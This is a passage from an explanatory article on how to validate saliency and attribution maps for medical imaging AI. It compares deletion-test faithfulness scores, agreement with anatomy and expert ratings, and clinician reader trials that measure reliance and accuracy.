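Differences between architectures can also produce a correlation that is absent within each one. Suppose three maps of one network score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on a metric, and three maps of another score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Their agreement with anatomy is 0.50, 0.60 and 0.50 for the first network and 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20 for the second. The correlation between score and agreement is zero within each network but 0.93 across all six maps, entirely because the two networks differ. This metric would not help a developer choose between maps of the same network.

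### Why stable maps might match anatomy

The metric that did well, which the study calls Robustness, measures how similar the maps are when the same network is retrained from different random starting weights. It agreed strongly with all three kinds of evidence and depended little on architecture, probably because repeated training runs tend to pick up the same strong signals in the data, while the noise in the maps changes from run to run. In brain MRI, the strong signals are mostly anatomical.

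Stability doesn't show that a map is faithful. An edge detector ignores the network, so its maps would be identical after every training run and would get a perfect stability score. Stable maps can also be clinically irrelevant. If most pneumothorax X-rays in an archive show a chest drain, every network trained on it will probably learn to rely on the drain, and the maps will be stable but clinically irrelevant. A faithful method can also get a poor stability score, because if one training run produces a network that relies on the drain and another produces one that relies on the lung edge, faithful maps of the two networks have to differ.

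A hospital that has bought one finished model would also find robustness hard to compute, because computing it requires several trained copies. Researchers rarely check it. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 studies, and 62 of them didn't evaluate the robustness of their explanations. Only two varied the network's starting weights.

### Anatomy as a yardstick

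Agreement with anatomy is a reasonable measure of clinical relevance but a poor measure of faithfulness. Morphometry examines each point in the brain separately and marks every place associated with the disease, whereas a network needs only enough of those places to make its prediction. If Alzheimer's disease has shrunk the hippocampus on both sides, a network may learn to use only the left one. A faithful map would then mark only the left hippocampus and miss half of the reference. Cai and colleagues made the same objection to retraining tests, which require a map to mark everything informative in the data.

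Networks can also use regions that are informative only in combination with others, as in the caudate example. Morphometry might not mark those regions, and an expert probably wouldn't either.

The negligible correlations in the June study are therefore evidence against using the affected metrics as a substitute for clinical relevance, but they don't show that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness.

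Anatomy is a better standard for judging explanations when researchers control what the network has to learn, as Siegel and colleagues did in their known-answer tasks. They also trained networks to predict a person's age from a scan. Nobody knows exactly which regions such a network should use, so they compared each person's top-ranked regions with markers of ageing from the literature. They describe this comparison as a test of plausibility.

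### Sixteen heatmaps and six neurosurgeons

Few studies have compared removal tests with doctors' opinions. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, by Jin, Li and Hamarneh, reviewed 102 papers on explanations in medical imaging and found that 5% had both computational and physician evaluations. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found that 10 studies (8%) had any human-centred validation.

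Jin, Li and Hamarneh's own 2022 experiment had both. They trained networks to distinguish lower-grade from high-grade gliomas (brain tumours) with about 88% accuracy. Each patient had four types of MRI image, called sequences: T1, T1C (T1 with a contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. Each sequence shows different properties of the same tissue, and one neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the reading time on T1C alone. A good map therefore has to mark the right place in the right sequence.

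One study tested 16 attribution methods in several ways. For the removal test, it measured the network's accuracy instead of a probability and reported each map's gain over random removal. In a survey, six neurosurgeons rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement.

A further measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), combines the location of the highlights with the importance of each sequence:

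$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m s_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of the map in sequence $m$ that lies inside the tumour outline, and $\varphi_m$ is the importance of that sequence to the network. To estimate $\varphi_m$, the researchers blanked the tumour in different combinations of sequences and calculated each sequence's Shapley value from the changes in accuracy. If T1C has an importance of 0.8 and 60% of its map lies inside the outline, and FLAIR has an importance of 0.2 and 10% of its map lies inside, MSFI is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

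They also built an artificial dataset in which they knew which image features determined the label. A generative model drew round tumours for one grade and irregular ones for the other. The tumour's shape on T1C always matched the label, while its shape on FLAIR matched 70% of the time. When the two shapes conflicted, the trained network followed T1C and was right in 99% of cases, so a faithful map should mark the tumour on T1C.

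The table lists average results for eight of the 16 methods, in order of their gain on the removal test.

| Method | Gain over random removal | MSFI, artificial tumours | MSFI, real patients | Neurosurgeons' rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| Feature ablation | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
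| Guided backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| Plain gradients | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.6 |

Across all 16 methods, the removal gain has little relation to the neurosurgeons' ratings. The correlation, calculated from the rounded averages, is −0.19, or −0.08 without LIME. LIME did best on the removal test but got one of the lowest ratings, and plain gradients got one of the highest ratings despite having one of the smallest gains. The removal gain also has little relation to MSFI on real patients (correlation 0.14).

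These figures are too uncertain to prove that no relation exists. With 16 methods, a correlation of −0.19 has a 95% interval from about −0.63 to 0.34. The ratings were also very noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure introduced earlier, was only 0.16. If we treat this as the reliability of one surgeon's rating, and all six surgeons rated every map, the reliability of their average is

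$$\frac{6 \times 0.16}{1 + 5 \times 0.16} \approx 0.53$$

Noise of this size would shrink even a perfect correlation to about $\sqrt{0.53} \approx 0.73$. So the data can rule out a strong relation between removal gain and rating, but not a modest one.

The two tests of faithfulness hardly agreed with each other either, with a correlation of −0.05 between the removal gain and MSFI on the artificial tumours. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two tests used different networks. Three of the four methods with the largest removal gains also build their maps by altering the input, much as the removal test does. In the artificial task, the grade depended on the tumour's shape, which is visible at its edge, so a map that marked a band just outside the outline could be faithful and still lose points.

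MSFI correlated moderately with the surgeons' ratings, at 0.43. A simpler measure, the share of the map inside the tumour without weighting by sequence, had the same correlation. The weighting therefore didn't improve the prediction, although it reflects how the surgeons described their work.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh concluded that all 16 methods failed to meet clinical requirements. They required a map to be faithful and its plausibility to help a doctor tell right predictions from wrong ones. For 12 of the methods, MSFI differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but the two distributions overlapped so much that a doctor looking at a single map could hardly have used the difference.

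### The guidelines and a second clinical task

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) extends this work with five criteria, based on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. Clinicians should be able to understand an explanation without technical training, and it should fit their clinical reasoning. It should be truthful, the paper's term for faithful, and quick to compute. Its plausibility should also be informative, meaning that plausible explanations go with right predictions and implausible ones with wrong predictions.

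The 16 methods passed the first criterion, partly passed the second and mostly passed the last, but failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. The guidelines don't set a numerical pass mark for a removal test, so "failed" is a judgement that the results were too low and too unstable.

The second task was to detect a tear in the meniscus, a piece of knee cartilage, on MRI. For one knee network, the best of the 16 maps beat its random control by only 0.05 (0.75 against 0.70). For one glioma network, the best map beat random removal by 0.68 (an area of 0.18 against 0.87).

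The difference between these results is little evidence of which task has better maps, because the glioma curves track accuracy and the knee curves track AUC. A network with no information has an AUC of 0.5, so the area for a knee map can fall far below 0.5 only if the network becomes systematically wrong. The glioma result suggests that something like this happened there. An average accuracy of 0.18 on a two-class task is much worse than tossing a coin, so the altered scans probably pushed the network towards the wrong grade as well as removing evidence. The researchers had replaced the removed features with zeros, and a network may treat zeros as a sign of one grade.

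Jin and colleagues used a control worth copying. They shuffled each map's own values, because methods differ in how many pixels they highlight and a single random ranking for all methods could have favoured maps that mark large areas. They repeated the shuffle 15 times for each map. However, shuffling breaks up solid regions.

### Maps that miss the tumour

A more recent benchmark found poor agreement with experts even when the networks were almost always right. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks to classify brain MRIs as showing one of three types of tumour or no tumour. An expert had outlined the tumour in 165 test images, and the outlined area covered 1.6% of the image on average.

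Grad-CAM on a convolutional network did best, with its brightest point inside the tumour in 25.5% of images. Many combinations of network and method were below 10%. Each network was at least 98% accurate on the collection these images came from. The class activation maps put between 0.25 and 6.2 times as much of their total value inside the tumour as an even spread would.

The Grad-CAM maps changed when Asare scrambled the networks' deeper layers, so they passed the standard check that a map depends on what the network has learned. That evidently doesn't guarantee that a map will look right to a clinician.

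Poor overlap with the tumour could result from an inaccurate map or from a network that relies on other parts of the image. Asare's results for one network, DINOv2-L, suggest that the map was largely responsible. On the same 40 images, Grad-CAM put 1.3% of its total value inside the tumour and 41.5% in a strip around the image's edge. When Asare covered small patches one at a time and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct class, 8.5% of the total effect fell inside the tumour, four times what would be expected by chance. Setting everything outside the brain to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If the network depended on the border as much as the heatmap implies, accuracy should have fallen further, although much of the background was probably already black.

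Another network, ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, showed the opposite difference. Grad-CAM put 9.6% of its value inside the tumour, but only 3.8% of the effect of covering patches fell there. The heatmap may therefore make the network seem more focused on the tumour than it is. This comparison isn't conclusive, because covering one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, and the patches are coarse compared with a small tumour. Still, a radiologist comparing these maps with the outlines would prefer Grad-CAM for ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny and the patch-covering map for DINOv2-L, and neither preference would show which map describes the network better.

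The networks may also have recognised some images without using the tumour. More than a third of the whole test set had a near-duplicate in the training data, and only six of the 165 outlined images had neither a duplicate nor a patient in the training set. Each class also came largely from particular source collections. A network that had memorised a patient's scan wouldn't need the tumour to classify it correctly, and a faithful map then wouldn't highlight the tumour.

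### A computed score and physicians' ratings

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Mayo Clinic, compared a computed explanation score with three physicians' ratings of 50 written explanations. The score's correlation with overall clinical usefulness was −0.15, with a 95% interval from about −0.41 to 0.14. This result is not evidence about whether deletion scores predict usefulness.

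The computed score mostly measured properties of the text, such as its length and how often it mentioned the patient's data. One component, meant to measure faithfulness to the model, was zero in every case because the software never received the model. The explanations were also defective; one template, for example, described normal or low temperatures as "fever". In addition, the physicians could see each patient's outcome and whether the model had been right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and limit their conclusion to the explanation system as they built it.

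The cases that the researchers had selected as poor explanations got the highest computed scores and the lowest ratings from physicians. Explanations scored higher when they repeated the names of clinical features, whether or not they used them correctly, so a high automatic score can be misleading.

### Studies with people outside medicine

The studies so far compare scores with medical evidence or opinions, so they measure plausibility more than usefulness. The first evidence on usefulness came from experiments with photographs. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants and 11 experts saw photographs with a network's labels and decided whether each label was right. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw similar photographs from the training data.

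The maps helped no more than the similar photographs did. On a harder task, telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the network alone. The automatic scores for the maps measured how well each map located the object in the photograph, and they correlated poorly with how well people and the network did together. This result is mainly a reason not to judge maps by their overlap with a box around the object.

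Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested automatic faithfulness scores more directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. About 1,150 online participants studied examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output on new images. A map counted as useful if people who studied with it predicted better than people who studied without one. This test is closer to the purpose of a faithful map, which is to show what a network depends on.

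The experiment had three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. In the second, a network identified leaves that most participants couldn't classify themselves. In the third, participants had to predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. Maps helped in the first two tasks, but none of the methods helped in the third. Scores that, like deletion, are based on altering the input and recording the network's output poorly predicted which methods helped. The experiment compared only a few attribution methods, so it could have detected only a strong relation between the scores and usefulness.

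The first task is the most relevant to clinical shortcuts, because a background that reveals the answer is much like a chest drain. People did learn to recognise the network's dependence on the background. In the third task, knowing which part of the image the network used was probably not enough, because a map can mark a dog's head without showing which property of the head caused the error.

Later work supports this explanation. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) developed *CRAFT*, which shows people examples of the visual concepts a network has learned and where they appear. It improved significantly on earlier methods in two of the same three tasks. This suggests that developers may make explanations more useful by changing the kind of explanation than by slightly improving the deletion score. The June 2026 study adds radiologists and medical images to this line of research, but it measured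 whether maps agree with clinical evidence, not whether people do better with them.

### Faithfulness as a precondition

Defenders of removal tests can answer that faithfulness was never supposed to predict usefulness, and that a map has to be faithful before anyone should ask whether it helps, just as a thermometer has to measure temperature before anyone asks whether taking temperatures improves care.

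Jin and colleagues argue for this order in their guidelines, where they call truthfulness the "gatekeeper" of informative plausibility. They observed that doctors tend to assume a heatmap shows the model's real reasons, and then accept the prediction if the heatmap looks sensible and reject it if it doesn't. If the heatmap is unfaithful, doctors may reject a correct prediction because of a bad explanation. If developers chose the heatmap for its plausibility, doctors may instead accept a wrong prediction because the explanation looks good.

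This reply is largely right about the correlations. Suppose there are ten maps. Two are unfaithful and never help anyone catch a model's error. The other eight are faithful, and they help to varying degrees for reasons unrelated to their deletion scores, such as how clearly they display the result. A study that includes only those eight will find no correlation between the score and usefulness, even though faithfulness is essential. To test whether faithfulness is necessary, a user study has to include unfaithful maps, such as shuffled maps or edge detector output, and check whether people do worse with them. Comparing several popular methods with similar scores can't test this.

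Whether a heatmap must be faithful to be useful depends on what it is used for. A safety reviewer who wants to know whether a model relies on chest drains needs a faithful map. A radiologist looking for a small nodule needs a map that marks nodules, and an unfaithful map that marks them may help more than a faithful one that marks the background. Developers who describe a heatmap as a way to find lesions should therefore test how well it finds them, because a deletion score doesn't measure that.

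Another problem is that the reply concerns faithfulness, but a map can score well on these tests without being faithful. In the glioma experiment, LIME ranked first on the removal test but close to last on the artificial tumours. A single removal test is too unreliable to screen maps on its own.

Even if a removal test screened maps reliably, it would only separate those that pass from those that fail. That would not justify preferring a map with a deletion score of 0.30 to one with 0.33 when both clearly beat a suitable random ranking. Published comparisons routinely pick the map with the best score anyway. A developer with 16 candidate maps could instead use removal tests with two replacements to discard those that do no better than their controls, then show the rest to clinicians without ranking them by score.

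## Validating an explanation with clinicians

Even when a map is faithful, a radiologist may see a highlighted chest drain and assume that the model has found the lung edge next to it, or may read the map correctly and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Deletion and insertion tests can't detect either problem because they involve only the model. A study with clinicians can show whether they interpret the map correctly, notice when the model is wrong, and make better decisions with the map than without it.

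Researchers can test how well clinicians interpret an explanation separately from how well they diagnose. If a saliency map highlights a chest drain, researchers can ask clinicians whether the model would still report a pneumothorax without the drain. They can then check the answers by running the model on a copy of the X-ray with the drain edited out, which is a single step of a deletion test. Colin and colleagues gave lay participants a similar task.

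### The decision and its users

A validation study needs a specific decision, such as whether a head CT shows a bleed, and participants who make that decision at work. Asking clinicians to rate a heatmap is easier but doesn't measure how they use it. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, call such ratings a proxy task. In a real task, the clinician makes a decision about a patient with the system's help. They surveyed 42 evaluations from 2018 to 2023 and found that few tested their results for statistical significance and many assessed an explanation without comparing it to anything.

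Results from one group of users may not apply to another. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted different information depending on their role and setting, and they cared more about how to act on a system's output than about how the system works. A developer who sells a bleed detector to emergency departments should therefore test it with emergency doctors, even if radiologists helped to build it.

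### Four study arms

The full design has four arms: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with the real map, and the answer with an uninformative map. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against no AI | 80% against 74% | The AI's answer |
| Real map against AI alone | 83% against 80% | Adding a map of any kind |
| Real map against uninformative map | 83% against 83% | The information in the map |

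The real map and the uninformative map each seem to add three points here, perhaps because any coloured overlay makes clinicians look at the scan for longer. Researchers who left out the uninformative map would have credited the attribution method with the gain.

An uninformative map has to look real, because clinicians would soon learn to ignore shuffled pixels, which look like static. Another patient's map, which is also used as a control in deletion tests, works better if it comes from an image with the same view and predicted diagnosis. Using archived cases makes this arm of the study safe, since no patient's treatment depends on the clinicians' answers.

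In a crossover design, each clinician reads the same cases in every arm, in random order, and so serves as their own control. Sessions are several weeks apart so that clinicians forget the images. *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* describes a randomised crossover trial with nine reviewers from four South Korean institutions.

In a validation study, the software should show its answer at the same point in the diagnosis as it will in the hospital. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied the order and found that people tended to defer more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. A study that follows this advice doesn't show what would happen in a hospital where the heatmap is already on the screen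 when the scan opens.

### Cases in which the AI is wrong

The study needs enough of the model's real errors, each with the map that the attribution method produced for it. Flipping some correct answers by hand is simpler, but it would pair those maps with predictions the model never made. The study should include both false alarms and misses. On a false alarm, the map can show a doctor which harmless spot the model took for a bleed, but on a missed bleed it may have nothing useful to mark.

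The reference diagnosis determines whether the AI counts as wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary-school students to look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, once unaided and once with a classifier's answer and its Grad-CAM map. With the AI's help, their accuracy against the public dataset's labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images and found 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

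The classifier had learned from the same dataset's labels. If those labels contain a systematic error, the model will probably repeat it, and a participant will gain a point for accepting the error and lose one for catching it. A trial with radiologists would have the same problem if it took its reference diagnoses from the labels that trained the model. The panel's own agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.38 for the yes-or-no diagnosis, where 1 is perfect), so its grades are an alternative reference rather than the truth. The students never saw the classifier's answer without the map, so the study did not measure what Grad-CAM added.

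### Measuring reliance instead of trust

Many studies ask clinicians whether they trust the system. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, namely how far the model changes a person's decisions. The two can differ, and *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it anyway.

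More reliance on the AI isn't always better. Suppose clinicians make a yes-or-no diagnosis in 100 cases, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Rejecting a wrong answer from the AI always gives the right one, because there are only two possible answers.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 76% | 92% |
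| Correct diagnoses | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With maps, agreement rises by 16 points, and a survey would probably find that trust rises too. Accuracy doesn't change, because clinicians accept eight more right answers but also eight more wrong ones. They also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without maps, they accept 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With maps, they accept 95% and 80%, so the gap shrinks from 45 points to 15.

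If the AI is right with probability $q$, and clinicians accept a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

The maps raise $a$ by 0.10 and $b$ by 0.40, so accuracy changes by 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0. The same changes in $a$ and $b$ would raise accuracy by five percentage points if the AI were right in 90% of cases, and lower it by five if the AI were right in 70%. Maps that left accuracy unchanged in the trial could therefore reduce it at a hospital where the AI performs worse.

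If researchers report both acceptance rates, each hospital can repeat this calculation with its own $q$. The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same, but they may not, because clinicians who rarely see an error probably become less watchful. Accuracy counts a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad, so the report should also include sensitivity and specificity.

This pattern also occurs in real data. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which did not study clinicians, explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI, mostly on trials where the AI was wrong, while accuracy barely changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately.

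Agreement also includes cases where the clinician would have given the same answer unaided. If researchers know the unaided answers, they can calculate how often clinicians who were wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often clinicians who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports both rates for professionals doing a dermatology task. On average, they switched to correct advice in only 10% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 85%. Misleading advice still lowered their accuracy on the affected cases from 51.0% to 43.9%.

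For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If a sonographer first estimates a gestational age of 150 days, the model estimates 170 and the sonographer settles on 163, the weight is 13/20 = 0.65. Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own, or didn't rely on it when its estimate was further away.

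Validation studies should also measure reading time. A map that adds ten seconds to each of 200 scans a day adds 33 minutes to a radiologist's work, which may or may not be worth a small gain in accuracy.

### Several readers and several cases

If 40 clinicians each read 100 scans, the study has 4,000 readings per arm but not 4,000 independent observations. Some clinicians benefit more from the map than others, and the map helps more on some scans than on others. If every clinician reads every scan in both arms, the variance of the average gain from the map is approximately

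$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}$$

for $R$ readers and $C$ cases. Here $\sigma_R$ describes how much the gain varies between readers, $\sigma_C$ how much it varies between cases, and $\sigma_E$ the remaining noise in a single reading. With invented values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, the 95% intervals are:

| Readers | Cases | Readings per arm | 95% interval for the gain |
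|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ± 4.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ± 3.3 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | ± 2.9 points |

Quadrupling the number of readers helps more than using ten times as many cases, because extra cases provide no information about how clinicians outside the study would respond. Researchers usually fit a regression model that includes the study arm, the reader and the case.

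The interval for wrong advice will be wider because it is based on fewer cases. If a study has 100 cases and the AI is right on 80, clinicians can over-rely on it in only 20, so the researchers should plan the sample size around those 20.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant recent trial. In three separate sessions, 125 clinicians from ten countries looked for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on the same 50 head CTs, once with no AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published what is evidently the same trial in 2026. According to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), the participants were 50 radiologists and 75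 less experienced clinicians, and the AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

When the AI was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a clinician who is right 80% of the time unaided, accuracy would rise to about 88%. This improvement reflects both the AI's answer and the annotations, but Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. Clinicians were 1.8 seconds faster per scan with annotated advice than with no AI, but the difference was not significant.

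This is good evidence that annotations can help, though not that they were faithful. The trial also had no arm with uninformative annotations.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This is partly due to the mix of right and wrong AI answers. With 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, rejecting 10% of the right answers causes as many errors as accepting 40% of the wrong ones. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance might do more harm.

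In another experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An explanation that corrected these mistakes would be useful even if it revealed nothing new about the scan.

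According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the skin study by Xu and colleagues in August 2026. In one experiment, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 skin images with help from an AI that was right on about 79% of them. They saw the AI's answer and confidence either alone or with a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and this share rose by 21.5 percentage points with AI.

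Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did so on average, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Clinicians did 8.1 points worse with language-model explanations than with the prediction alone, with a 95% interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each group.

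Wrong advice from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist it. But the physicians' accuracy was already so low that it could not have fallen much. It would also have stayed the same if physicians had replaced their own wrong diagnoses with the AI's wrong ones. When there are dozens of possible diagnoses, researchers need to count how often clinicians adopt the AI's wrong answer.

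Xu and colleagues also classified participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and found that these participants had performed worse unaided. This result follows partly from the definition. A physician who rarely recognises the disease will usually fail on the two or three images where the AI is wrong, and so may count as deferential without having followed the AI.

A parallel experiment with 623 lay people is easier to interpret, because they only had to distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole and were right 69.7% of the time unaided. Seeing the AI's answer with a Grad-CAM heatmap raised their accuracy by 9.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15.3 points when it was wrong. The heatmap made little difference in either case, since the answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6.

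Nicolson and colleagues measured the gain from an explanation separately from the gain from the prediction. In each of three stages, nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding an explanation, which compared parts of the image with training images, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this gain was not significant. The model alone had an error of only 9.4 days.

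Some participants did worse with explanations than without them. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Confidence rose slightly on average, but appropriate reliance barely changed, from 65.8% to 69.2%. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The researchers also compared the stages as if different people had completed each one, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

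*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* comes closest to isolating the effect of attribution maps. Clinicians diagnosed genetic conditions from facial photographs. One group saw the AI's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw saliency maps and scores for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had limited impact on their diagnoses overall.

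Explanations have also helped clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when given explanations that resembled their own reasoning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made them better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

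The format of an explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations that language models wrote for radiology cases. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors use such lists every day, so a familiar format isn't necessarily safe.

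### Earlier trials

In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Prinster and colleagues compared two types of explanation. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, radiologists who saw local explanations, which point to features of the image at hand, became more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw global explanations, which are based on typical examples. Greater receptivity helps only when the advice is right. The radiologists were largely unaware that the explanations had influenced them, which is another reason to measure behaviour instead of asking about trust.

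In the randomised study mentioned earlier (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023), image-based explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. This result suggests that hospitals can't count on a heatmap on a chest drain to alert the doctor to a shortcut, though many people had hoped it would. Finding shortcuts is better left to people who review many maps together before the model goes into use.

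*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 clinician evaluations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used examples or medical concepts did better on objective measures in several studies. The trials above are consistent with these findings, since the clearest gains came from annotated scans and from explanations written in clinical terms.

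### Limits of human studies

Clinicians can prefer a map that is plausible but unfaithful, and a study of their decisions may not reveal it. Suppose the drain-dependent pneumothorax model comes with a map that always marks the lung edge. Most test patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, so the model is usually right, the map looks sensible, and the doctors' accuracy goes up, which makes the study a success. But the map also makes the model's output look well founded for patients whose pneumothorax has not yet been treated, and the model is much worse on those patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this kind of effect an "illusion of interpretability".

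Samples are often small. Ud Din and colleagues treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The study by Nicolson and colleagues shows why, since its ten participants differed enough that replacing two of them could have noticeably changed the average.

Reader studies also differ from practice. Xu and colleagues gave physicians a photograph but not the patient's age or history, and the physicians could not examine the skin. In the brain-scan trial, no urgent calls interrupted the participants. Study participants may also be more alert than usual, because they know someone is checking their answers and may guess some of the advice is wrong. A trial during routine care avoids these problems, but errors may be so rare that measuring over-reliance takes months.

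Finally, a map might help doctors less than other information shown in its place. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that doctors mainly need to know how reliable each piece of advice is, for example through a calibrated confidence score or a warning that the scan is unlike the training data. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) provides some support from an experiment with 272 participants, whose decisions improved when they were told how the AI had performed on similar cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. A developer could test reliability information in an additional study arm.

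### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask

Medical device regulators have focused on how well clinicians and software work together rather than on heatmap scores. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, when a person uses a model's output, developers should consider whether people can interpret it and how the human and the AI perform as a team. The principles don't require an attribution map or set a minimum faithfulness score.

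Reporting guidelines recommend similar evidence. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for randomised trials of AI systems, researchers should explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and report any analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI covers the first, small-scale evaluations in live clinical use. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* summarises it as recommending that these evaluations address workflow, human factors and unintended burdens as well as accuracy.

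A good deletion score meets none of these requests, while a reader study that reports results separately for right and wrong advice meets most of them. Only a live evaluation can show how the map affects workflow in a busy department.

### Dividing the work

Deletion and insertion tests should come first because they take much less time than a study with clinicians. In a study with 40 clinicians and 100 cases, each map adds 4,000 readings, or about 133 hours of clinicians' time at two minutes per reading. Testing 16 candidate maps would take more than 2,000 hours, so a developer can realistically show clinicians only one or two of the maps that pass the deletion and insertion tests.

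The combined results suggest what to do with each map:

| Deletion and insertion tests | Study with clinicians | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better than controls | Better decisions | Show the map to clinicians |
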